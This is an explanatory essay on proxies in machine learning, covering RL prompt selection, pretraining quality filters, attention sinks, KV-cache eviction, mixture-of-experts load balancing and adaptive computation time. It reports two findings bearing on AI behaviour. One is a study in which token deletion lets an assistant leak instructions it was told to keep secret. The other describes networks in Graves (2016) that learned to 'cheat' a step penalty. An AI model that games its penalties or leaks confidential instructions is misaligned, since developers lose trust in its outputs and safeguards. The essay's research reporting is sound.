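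To learn a prompt's success rate, the developer has to generate answers, which uses the compute that selection is meant to save. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) estimates the rate from earlier attempts instead. It keeps a Beta distribution for each prompt, which represents how plausible each possible success rate is. For example, if all rates start out equally plausible and the model gets 3 of 8 answers right, the result is a Beta(4, 6) distribution, with an average of 0.4. The system draws a random value from each prompt's distribution and picks the prompts whose values are closest to a target. A prompt with few attempts has a wide distribution, so its value sometimes lands near the target and the prompt gets another try. This reduces the problem of selective measurement, but old attempts become misleading as the model improves.

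Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the prompt's text, is a substitute that takes even less compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) found that prompts with lower perplexity had higher success rates on a set of mathematics problems. The 20% of prompts with the lowest perplexity gave a stronger signal early in training, while the 20% with the highest became useful later. Perplexity is therefore a proxy for the success rate, which is a proxy for what the model could learn. Always preferring low or high perplexity would be wrong for part of the training.

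A prompt can also score high when the model learns little from it. If a model guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options, *p* is 0.25 and U for eight answers is 0.90, even though the reasoning behind a right answer may be worthless. Conversely, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 66% of groups, so a filter that drops prompts after one such group would often discard the problem, even if it is exactly the kind the developer wants the model to solve.

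### Filtering text by quality

Developers must first choose the text for pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Developers often train a small classifier to tell Common Crawl pages apart from a curated collection, then keep the pages that most resemble the collection. GPT-3's developers discarded about 98.7% of their data this way.

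Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested whether stricter filtering is always better. The classifier scored Common Crawl pages by comparing them with OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages. A page passed if its score exceeded 1 − τ, where τ was drawn at random from a Pareto distribution, so some low-scoring pages got through. By changing the distribution, Gao made six filters that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on the output of each. Every training set held 40 GB of text, so stricter filters required more raw data but didn't reduce the amount of training text.

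Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose, then fell, as the filter became stricter. Some tasks showed no clear trend, but most of the others followed this pattern, and the strictest filter was rarely the best. The error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not differences between training runs. Gao tested only one classifier and one model size, so the turning points may differ for others.

Gao speculates that this is regressional Goodhart's law, because the strictest filters keep pages that superficially resemble good text. But independent, normally distributed errors would not explain the fall, since stricter selection would still raise average quality. The cause could be heavy-tailed errors or a score that leaves out something valuable.

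In a second experiment, Gao measured how much of each filtered set resembled books and how much resembled medical abstracts. As filtering became stricter, the share of book-like text held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to drop earlier. Accuracy on a related task fell somewhat later in each case. Both shares should have grown if the classifier had recognised good writing in general. It had measured resemblance to one collection, so the filter discarded good text of other kinds along with the bad.

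One fix is to choose the classifier's training examples by whether they improve the language model. *MiniCPM4* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that text which improves a language model in training is also good for teaching a classifier to identify useful text. This ties the examples to the goal of a better model, but the classifier still ranks all other text by its resemblance to them.

A filter may succeed for a different reason than its designer thinks. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), summarising the evidence in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, write that filtering with a quality classifier may raise benchmark scores without making the model better at predicting the high-quality text itself. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains this by showing that the method gives more weight to the part of the curated collection farthest from ordinary web text. The top-ranked pages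 are therefore unlike ordinary web text, but not necessarily typical of the collection.

Mohri and colleagues go further and find that, with enough computation, training on unfiltered data worked better than using any filter they tested. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and compared it with five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each dataset, often for many passes, and measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered ones and showed no sign of catching up. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. They even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words still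 appeared together.

This is consistent with Gao's result, because he kept the amount of text fixed, so his filters differed only in which pages they selected. In the newer experiment, filtering also left the model with less text. There is little need to rank text when there is enough computation to train on all of it, but Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to be important when computation is scarce. They estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would start to outperform training on text from one standard filter at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. They extrapolated that estimate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, 1/24,000 of the full pool.

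More computation also wouldn't help with text that is confidently wrong. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if its training text repeats the claim often enough. In a brief check of Common Crawl on four academic subjects, they found at least ten times as many documents supporting the correct answers as refuting them. Their result therefore depends on false statements staying rare, and they don't know how the growing share of AI-generated pages will affect it.

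## Do a transformer's attention weights show which inputs matter?

Developers use a transformer's attention weights to decide which tokens to drop from memory, and researchers have used them to explain a model's answers. Both uses treat a large weight as a sign that a token matters. But a token can also get a large weight when no token is relevant, because the weights must sum to one.

### How attention works

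Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares its query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √*d*) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and sum to one.

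For example, a model reads a start-of-text marker followed by "the blue box", and one head updates "box". (The numbers are invented.) The query is (2, 1, 0, 1) and the start marker's key is (2, 1, 3, 1). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 6, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 3.

| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 3 | 0.644 | (0.02, 0.01) | (0.013, 0.006) |
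| the | 0 | 0.032 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.016, 0.016) |
| blue | 1 | 0.087 | (2, −1) | (0.174, −0.087) |
| box | 2 | 0.237 | (1, 2) | (0.237, 0.474) |
| Total | | 1.000 | | (0.440, 0.409) |

The start marker has almost two-thirds of the attention weight but contributes less than 3% of the output, because its value is close to zero. The word "the" contributes more to the output than the start marker does, with a twentieth of the weight.

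The start marker adds almost nothing to the output itself, but deleting it would change the output a great deal because its weight keeps the other tokens' contributions small. Without it, the other three weights would have to sum to one, so each would grow by a factor of 2.8, and the output would rise to (1.200, 1.131).

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real head in the language model Gemma 7B that works this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts its weight there. Otherwise it puts its weight on the start marker, which has the smallest value of all the tokens, so the head leaves the current token almost unchanged.

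### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the pattern while trying to run language models on text of unlimited length. A model stores the keys and values of the tokens it has read in a key-value cache, which grows with every token. The simplest way to limit the cache is to keep only the most recent tokens. When Xiao and colleagues did this with Llama-2-13B, the model failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out. They measured its perplexity on a 65,000-token book, with room for 1,024 tokens in the cache:

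| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The line breaks worked nearly as well as the original words, so the model needed tokens in the first positions, but it mattered little which ones. Other models depended on these positions much less. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90 without its first tokens.

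Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks and attribute them to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. The unneeded weight tends to go to the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. In larger models, sinks can take up most of the attention. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) and 78% in the largest (405 billion) gave the first token at least 80% of their weight on average.

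Later experiments support the link to the softmax. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks nearly disappeared when a sigmoid function, which weights each token separately, replaced the softmax. The models predicted text about as well, and the sinks returned when the weights again had to sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a model must average the past tokens when it sees a trigger and output zero otherwise. It proves that a one-layer softmax model can solve this task only by putting almost all its weight on a fixed token whenever the trigger is absent. The proof doesn't cover other tasks, which may not require a sink.

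*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed current account of sinks, in which a sink turns a head off. The team trained a series of models with 7 billion parameters, changing one feature at a time. In the standard model, 46% of heads had a sink. Adding a gate that could shrink each head's output depending on the text cut the share to about 5%, and the model predicted text equally well. A gate with fixed settings left the share above 40%. So the sinks had been providing a necessary way to turn heads off at certain moments.

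Barbero and colleagues suggest that switching off is useful because it limits how much the attention layers mix information between tokens. Without that limit, the tokens could become too similar to tell apart after dozens of layers. In Gemma 7B, changing one word in a prompt disturbed the other tokens much more when the start marker was missing. But the model was not trained without the marker, which could cause some of the disturbance.

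Researchers disagree about how the length of training texts affects attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues found more sinks in models trained on longer texts and almost none in those trained on 128 tokens at a time. Sun and colleagues found sinks in 42% of heads even when the maximum was 256 tokens. The share fell to 13% when they used a maximum of 4,096 tokens but did not train on predictions from the first 1,024 positions. They conclude that sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. The two groups used models of very different sizes (120 million and 7 billion parameters), which may explain part of the disagreement.

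*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) offers a rival explanation. It reports that in Llama 2 the first token's internal representation jumps in size in the same layer where the sink appears, and suggests that this jump triggers the sink. But when Sun and colleagues removed most of the jump by changing how the model rescales its numbers, 45% of heads still had a sink. A model can therefore form sinks without a large jump, though the jump may help ordinary models form them.

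### Background patches that store information

A sink could also be a place where a model stores information for later, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes. The best evidence for storage comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and treat each one as a token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that attention maps in these models often highlight a few patches of plain background. In DINOv2, about 2% of patches had representations roughly ten times as large as the rest, and these patches tended to look almost the same as their neighbours.

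Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read information from single patches. The classifiers identified a patch's position 42% of the time from an ordinary patch, but only 23% of the time from an oversized one. They identified the type of aircraft in the whole picture 17% of the time from an ordinary patch and 79% of the time from an oversized one. The model seems to have discarded the local content of redundant patches and reused them to store facts about the whole image. A patch of empty sky can therefore be important to the model's answer because of the information stored there, even if the sky itself is irrelevant.

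### Giving the model somewhere else to put it

Darcet and colleagues gave the model a few spare tokens, called registers, to use during processing, and discarded them at the end. The oversized tokens disappeared from the image patches. This matters most for programs that find objects using the model's internal maps. On one set of photos, one such program's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with a second model, but fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, with a third. Retraining may not be necessary, since *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to get a similar effect by editing the activity of the neurons that create the oversized tokens.

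Xiao and colleagues tried the same idea in small language models by putting one learned token at the start of every training text. A model trained this way needed only that token and recent text, but without the token its perplexity rose from 18 to 1,235.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, instead gave each head a gate, as Sun and colleagues later did. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so the head can produce almost no output without needing an attention sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, gating reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76.

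Removing the sinks only partly explains the lower perplexity. When Qiu and colleagues tried a gate that could not go below 0.5, 45% of the attention stayed on the first token, but perplexity still improved by almost half as much. They think gates also help by letting the model compute more complex functions. They also compared two smaller models, one with gates and one without, on a test of long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the length both had trained on, the models scored about the same (79.8 with gates and 79.5 without). When Qiu and colleagues extended both to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the other 31.7. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), developers have since built this kind of gate into production models such as Qwen3-Next.

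Gates and registers remove one misleading pattern from attention weights, but the weights still do not measure importance. If a gate is at 0.05, a token with an attention weight of 0.9 contributes only 4.5% of its value vector.

### Deciding what to forget

Some systems use attention weights to decide which tokens to delete from the key-value cache. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to score each token, keep the highest-scoring ones up to a fixed limit, and delete the rest. The model cannot use a deleted token for the rest of the text, so the score has to predict how useful each token will be later.

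*H2O* (2023) introduced a popular version that divides the cache equally between the most recent tokens and "heavy hitters", the tokens that have received the most total attention. But a running total favours early tokens, because more tokens can attend to them.

Suppose a text has ten tokens and each one gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token. The first token receives all of its own attention, half of the second token's, a third of the third's, and so on, for a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93. The tenth token receives only a tenth of its own attention, for a total of 0.1.

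| Position | Total | Average per token that could attend to it | Total from the last three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.93 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The ranking in the second column is purely a measurement artefact. Averaging reduces the bias but does not remove it, because early tokens also share attention with fewer other tokens. *AhaKV* (2025) proves that total attention falls with position under a similar assumption, and proposes adding up only the attention from recent tokens. The last column does this, and it treats the first eight positions equally. In real models, this method can create a bias towards later tokens, because nearby tokens tend to attend to each other more, as *EMS* (2024) points out.

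Deletion also makes the measurement selective, because only tokens still in the cache can add to their scores. *Inf-MLLM* (2024) reports that after several rounds of deletion, old tokens can block newer ones more relevant to the conversation, until the cache hardly changes. It therefore adds a bonus for new tokens.

#### Adding the size of the value

Running totals also ignore the value vectors. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) corrects this by multiplying a token's attention score by the size of its value, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In the example of the blue box, the scores become:

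| Token | Weight | Size of value | Weight × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.644 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| the | 0.032 | 1 | 0.03 |
| blue | 0.087 | 3 | 0.26 |
| box | 0.237 | 3 | 0.71 |

The corrected score is a better guide to what each token adds, but it ranks the start marker last, even though deleting that marker would nearly triple the output. The plain total would keep the start marker, but for the wrong reason. A system that uses the corrected score therefore needs a separate rule to protect sinks such as the start marker.

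In tests with two models on 16 long-text tasks, the corrected score did better than attention alone on most kinds of task. But *KVCompose* (2025) found that attention alone was reliable enough for its own method, even though the values varied in size by a factor of up to about 100. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) looks for the cause of such differences at the boundary between kept and deleted tokens. A correction changes what the system keeps only if it moves tokens across that boundary.

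#### What deletion loses

Average scores on standard tests can hide serious losses. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested prompts with several instructions and found that deleting tokens could affect some instructions much more than others. For example, a company might tell its assistant to answer politely and to keep the instructions secret. If the system deletes mostly tokens from the second instruction, the assistant still answers politely but may reveal the instructions to a user who asks. In the study, the frequency of such leaks depended on the deletion method, the order of the instructions and which instruction lost the most tokens. The paper proposes a remedy called fair eviction, which gives developers more control over how deletions are spread across instructions.

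The importance of an instruction like this is hard to measure with any score based on past attention, because few tokens are likely to attend to the instruction until someone asks for the secret.

### Training a selector to imitate attention

A system can also keep every token and choose a few to read each time, so a token that it ignores now remains available later. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a large language model that does this. A small component called the lightning indexer scores each earlier token *s* for the current token *t*:

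I(*t*, *s*) = Σⱼ *w*(*t*, *j*) × max(0, *q*(*t*, *j*) · *k*(*s*))

The indexer has its own short queries *q* and keys *k*. The index *j* runs over its heads, whose weights *w* depend on the current token. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text.

DeepSeek's developers started with an existing model and trained the indexer in two stages. First they froze the rest of the model and let it attend to everything. For each token, they added up the attention weights over all heads, rescaled the sums to total one, and trained the indexer to match the result. Then they limited the main attention to tokens the indexer selected and trained the whole model on 944 billion tokens. The indexer still learned only to match the main attention, now over only the selected tokens, while the rest of the model learned to predict text.

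The indexer therefore inherits several features of its target:

- The target contains no value vectors, so a token can rank high even if it would add nothing.
- Adding up the heads can hide a token that only one head needs. With 100 heads, a token that gets 0.9 of one head's weight and nothing from the others has an average of 0.009. A token that gets 0.01 from every head ranks above it.
- If sinks take 80% of the total attention, the loss gives only a fifth of its weight to how well the indexer matches the distribution over all the other tokens.

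Selecting a sink does little harm, since it takes only one of 2,048 places and the model may need it. The second stage of training also offers some protection, because the rest of the model can adapt to the selection, for example by copying useful information into tokens the indexer tends to choose. But the indexer never learns directly from a bad prediction. If it leaves out a token the model needed, its second-stage loss doesn't include that token.

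#### Does it lose anything?

The published comparisons found little or no loss in performance. DeepSeek's developers compared an experimental version, V3.2-Exp, with the model they started from, V3.1-Terminus, and reported similar results on standard tests and similar ratings from users. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, and also did better on a test about long stories. These results are good evidence that selection did not ruin the model, but they don't rule out a loss, because V3.2-Exp had also received much more training, which could have made up for one.

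The choice of test matters too, because a developer who uses only one benchmark can miss most of a drop in performance. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that one version of DeepSeek-V3.2 with an altered indexer lost 2.7 points on the benchmark LongBench but 29.8 on its successor, LongBench v2. After distillation, which trains one model or component to imitate another, the losses shrank to 1.1 and 5.2 points.

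Each of the indexer's scores takes little computation, but it still scores every earlier token for each new one, so its total computation grows with the square of the text's length, as *ADIndex* (2026) notes. Researchers are therefore building faster approximations of the indexer. *AttentionIndex* (2026) evaluates these methods partly by recall, the share of the indexer's top choices that they also find. Recall measures agreement with the indexer, which approximates attention, and attention is itself a proxy for importance. A method with 95% recall could therefore still miss the sentence that answers the user's question.

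According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 of the 41 long-range layers in DeepSeek's later model V4-Flash use an indexer to select 512 entries, and the other 20 read a version of the cache compressed by a factor of 128. Compression doesn't leave any token out entirely, but it keeps much less detail about each one.

### Can attention weights explain an answer?

Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on a range of language tasks in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that the weights often did not correlate with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. They also found that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. If a model gives a film review the same rating whether the weight is on "dull" or on "the", the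 weight on "dull" does not explain the rating.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. The rest of the model learned together with its attention weights, so replacing the weights afterwards creates a combination that training never produced. They propose four tests:

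- Replace the weights with equal ones, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
- Train the model several times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Put the weights into a simpler model and see whether they help it.
- Train a complete model to make the same predictions with different weights.

They could still find alternative weights that gave the same predictions, but those weights did poorly in the simpler model. The original weights had therefore captured something useful about the text that the alternatives missed.

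Both results can be true. Two sets of weights give the same output whenever the tokens that gain weight have the same value vectors as the tokens that lose it, so the output doesn't determine the weights. But the model still used one particular set. Jain and Wallace have the stronger case that a weight doesn't measure how much an input mattered, though Wiegreffe and Pinter have the stronger case that the weights aren't meaningless.

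Attention weights may not help people even when they agree with other measures of importance. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention correlated well with the importance of the inputs. They asked whether showing people the attention weights increased their trust in the model and reliance on it, and concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation.

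The 2019 dispute was largely about recurrent networks, an older design that typically had a single attention step. Attention weights are harder to interpret in transformers because transformers have many layers. By the middle layers, the representation at the position of "box" also contains information from "blue" and other words, so a large weight on that position no longer shows which word mattered.

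### Reading a weight and removing an input

An attention weight describes one step of a calculation the model has carried out. Removing an input tests what the model would have done without it, including effects through other tokens, heads and layers. The start marker in the example has a weight of 0.644. Setting its contribution to zero changes the output by less than 3%, because the marker itself adds little. Deleting it before the softmax almost triples the output, because the other tokens then take up its weight.

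The effect of removing an input also depends on what replaces it. When Xiao and colleagues deleted the first four tokens, perplexity rose about a thousandfold, but replacing them with line breaks raised it by only 4%. Someone who tried only deletion might have concluded that the book's opening words were essential for predicting the rest.

Deleting part of the input can also make a model fail just because it wasn't trained on inputs with that part missing. Barbero and colleagues trained one small model with a marker always in first position and another without that requirement. Removing the marker raised the first model's loss from 2.69 to 7.56 and the second's from 2.69 to 2.70.

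Removal can miss important inputs too. If a contract states a deadline twice, deleting either mention may leave the model's answer unchanged, so both would appear unimportant. Deleting both together would show that the model needs one of them, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the length of the text, and 20 sentences can be deleted in more than a million combinations.

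## What do models optimise when they learn where to spend computation?

Attention weights select among a transformer's inputs, but some models also learn how to allocate their computation. In some, a learned component routes each token to part of the network. Reasoning models learn how many tokens to write before they answer. Ideally, both choices would depend on how much the computation improves the answer. In practice, developers steer them with quantities that are easier to measure, such as how evenly a model uses its parts or how many steps it takes.

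### Choosing an expert for each token

A layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. A small component called the router gives each expert *i* a score *s*ᵢ for the token. The layer runs the *K* experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

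Without a constraint, the router tends to favour a few experts. If one expert starts with slightly higher scores by chance, it receives more tokens, so training updates it more often and it gets better at processing them. The router then learns to score it even higher. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, trained models with 64 experts per layer and nothing to prevent this. Between 16% and 24% of the experts each ended up with less than a hundredth of an equal share of the tokens.

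This resembles the urn model in which an officer kept returning to the same place, except that those visits changed only the records, while the extra tokens here improve the expert. Expert 1 may now be the best choice for most tokens, but the router gets no data on how good the others would have become with the same training.

Using a few experts much more than others also slows the model down. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and the other processors have to wait for the one with the busiest expert.

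### A loss for balance

Developers usually correct the imbalance by adding a penalty to the training loss. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) penalised variation in the experts' loads. A later and now standard version is

balancing loss = α × *N* × Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens that expert *i* receives, *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training can't adjust *f*ᵢ directly because it is a count. It lowers the loss by changing the probabilities, and pushes each *P*ᵢ down in proportion to *f*ᵢ.

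In an invented example, a layer has four experts, each token goes to one expert, and α = 1. Expert 1 receives 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each, with average probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The loss is 4 × (0.7 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 1.36. If every expert had a quarter of the tokens and an average probability of 0.25, the loss would be 1. In the uneven case, the loss pushes down expert 1's probability seven times as strongly as each of the others', so probability moves from expert 1 to them.

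However, a low loss doesn't guarantee balance. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes that balanced routing does not give the lowest loss. Suppose the router sends 40% of tokens to expert 1 by a narrow margin, giving it a probability of 0.28 against 0.24 for each of the others. It splits the remaining tokens evenly among experts 2 to 4, giving the chosen expert a probability of 1 each time. Expert 1 now has twice as many tokens as any other expert, but its average probability is only 0.11, and the loss is 0.89.

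Even perfect balance is only a proxy for a useful division of labour. Suppose the training text contains equal amounts of code, mathematics, fiction and law:

| Routing | Loss over all the text | Average loss over batches with one subject each |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 gets 70% of every subject | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Every subject spread evenly over the experts | 1 | 1 |
| Each subject goes to its own expert, with probability 1 | 1 | 4 |

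The loss is the same whether or not the experts have specialised when it is computed over all the text, but it penalises specialisation heavily when it is computed over batches with one subject each. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the underlying conflict between the uneven specialisation the model may need and the even load the hardware needs.

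### Which tokens to balance over

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, found that most open-source training software computes something close to the last column. Each group of processors works on a micro-batch of a few sequences, often all from one subject. The software computes the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averages the results. Qiu and colleagues instead made the processors share their counts, so that *f*ᵢ covered many micro-batches at once. They compared the two methods on models of three sizes, using perplexity, a general-knowledge test (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8k):

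| Total parameters | Balance over | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 sequences | 7.347 | 48.97 | 21.30 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 sequences | 7.198 | 49.84 | 25.40 |
| 15 billion | 16 sequences | 5.778 | 59.99 | 48.07 |
| 15 billion | 512 sequences | 5.603 | 60.78 | 54.28 |
| 43 billion | 8 sequences | 5.862 | 54.98 | 42.08 |
| 43 billion | 128 sequences or more | 5.779 | 57.30 | 46.32 |

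The experts also divided up the subjects more clearly with the wider balance. Many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas with balance over micro-batches, none exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they judged specialisation mainly by these frequencies. A high selection frequency on mathematics doesn't show that an expert is good at it.

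The wider count might have helped only because it was less noisy. To check, they computed *f*ᵢ from a random sample of the whole batch that had as many tokens as one micro-batch. In a shorter run of the smallest model, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, close to the whole batch's 8.038 and much better than the ordinary micro-batch's 8.167. So the variety of the tokens mattered much more than their number. Weakening the penalty instead, to a half or an eighth of its strength, improved perplexity by at most 0.013.

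The choice of balance matters most at the start of training. A model that switched to the wider balance after a tenth of training finished with a perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.199 for one that used it throughout and 7.383 for one that never did. This fits earlier findings that routing choices settle early.

The wider balance slowed the largest model's training steps by 5.8%, mostly because the load was less even across individual processors. Adding back a very weak micro-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6%, but perplexity rose from 5.779 to 5.795.

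### Balancing without the extra loss

The balancing loss changes the same router weights that the model uses to predict text, so the two aims can interfere with each other. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving each expert a bias *b*ᵢ. The layer picks the experts with the highest *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ but still weights their outputs by *s*ᵢ alone. After each batch, an expert's bias falls by 0.001 if it received more tokens than average and rises by 0.001 if it received fewer.

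In the four-expert example, the gap between expert 1's bias and the others' widens by 0.002 per batch. A token with scores of 0.40 for expert 1 and 0.35 for expert 2 would switch to expert 2 after 26 batches if the load stayed uneven that long.

In a model with 1 billion parameters, this method lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50, and the busiest expert's load fell from 72% above an equal share to 4% above it. With 3 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 7.97 to 7.92 and the excess load from 52% to 4%. But improving the balance further did not improve the predictions. A variant that changed each bias in proportion to the imbalance cut the excess load in the smaller model from 4.4% to 2.8%, while perplexity went from 9.50 to 9.53, a difference small enough to be chance.

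The bias method still requires choosing which tokens to count. With this method, Qiu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.521 using counts from micro-batches and 8.080 using counts from the whole batch, a larger gap than they had found for the balancing loss.

Developers still use the method, with modifications. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds a small balancing loss that prevents extreme imbalance within a single sequence. In that model's first few layers, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts, so the model cannot learn to favour some of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shrinks the bias updates late in training, when unusual batches may change the routing too much. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that the original rule failed to keep the load balanced in a model of brain scans, and replaces the fixed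 step with one proportional to the imbalance.

Hou and Yurtsever also use a proportional step, and they tested how well each method copes when the training data change. They trained models with 64 experts per layer on books, then switched to code halfway through:

| Method | Busiest expert, load above an equal share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 608% | 3.30 |
| Balancing loss | 127% | 3.29 |
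| Bias, fixed step | 80% | 3.31 |
| Bias, proportional step | 40% | 3.30 |

The excess load fell to a fifteenth of its original value, and perplexity didn't improve. The result without balancing comes from a single run, but it suggests that balancing the load here helped hardware efficiency more than prediction quality.

Balance did more harm in a second test. Hou and Yurtsever took OLMoE, an open model already trained on varied text, and continued its training on code alone. They measured how much a text's subject revealed about which experts the model used. This measure is 0 if the model uses the experts in the same proportions for every subject, and it can be at most 1.95.

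| Method | Busiest expert, load above an equal share | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, earlier text | MMLU | Link between subject and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 583% | 2.19 | 7.23 | 0.50 | 0.137 |
| Balancing loss | 443% | 2.19 | 7.21 | 0.49 | 0.110 |
| Bias, fixed step | 101% | 2.19 | 7.36 | 0.46 | 0.074 |
| Bias, proportional step | 90% | 2.19 | 7.39 | 0.46 | 0.074 |

All four models learned code equally well, but the two best-balanced ones forgot more of the earlier text. With twice as much training on code, the gap on earlier text grew to 7.33 against 7.98. On a mixed corpus, the two bias methods had barely weakened specialisation (0.145 against 0.146 without balancing), but on code alone, an even load means spreading one subject over every expert. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the reassigned tokens overwrite what those experts had learned. When they set the biases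 to zero after training, perplexity fell on both kinds of text and most of the imbalance returned. The biases had evidently been sending some tokens to less suitable experts.

### Learning when to stop

A model can also learn how long to work on an input. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016), the network takes several steps on each input and produces a number *h* between 0 and 1 after each one. It stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its final output is an average of the steps' outputs, weighted by *h*, except that the last step's weight is *R*, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier values of *h*. If *h* is 0.3, 0.4 and then 0.5, the network stops after three steps and weights them by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

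The network would usually go on for as long as it could, so training also charges it for time:

total loss = prediction loss + τ × (number of steps + *R*)

When networks had to decide whether a list held an odd number of ones, those with a low enough τ erred less than 5% of the time, against almost 40% for networks restricted to one step. On sorting, the error fell from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation. Graves found that the results depended heavily on τ and had no principled way to choose it. On a logic task, a high τ made networks stop after one step, while some other networks took more than ten steps on a single logical operation.

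An alternative penalty failed in a way that closely fits Goodhart's law, though Graves doesn't mention the law. It treated each *h* as the probability of stopping at that step and penalised the expected number of steps. Suppose *h* is 0.98 at the first step, 0 at the next eight and 1 at the tenth. The expected number is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, but the network carries out all ten steps. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, and the networks compensated by making the last output's values much larger than the first's. They could then use the result of the last step while being penalised for little more than one. Graves writes that they learned to "cheat", and he penalised the actual number of steps instead.

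*PonderNet* (2021) averages the loss from each step rather than the output. That should also close this loophole, because an enormous final output can't make up for a bad first one.

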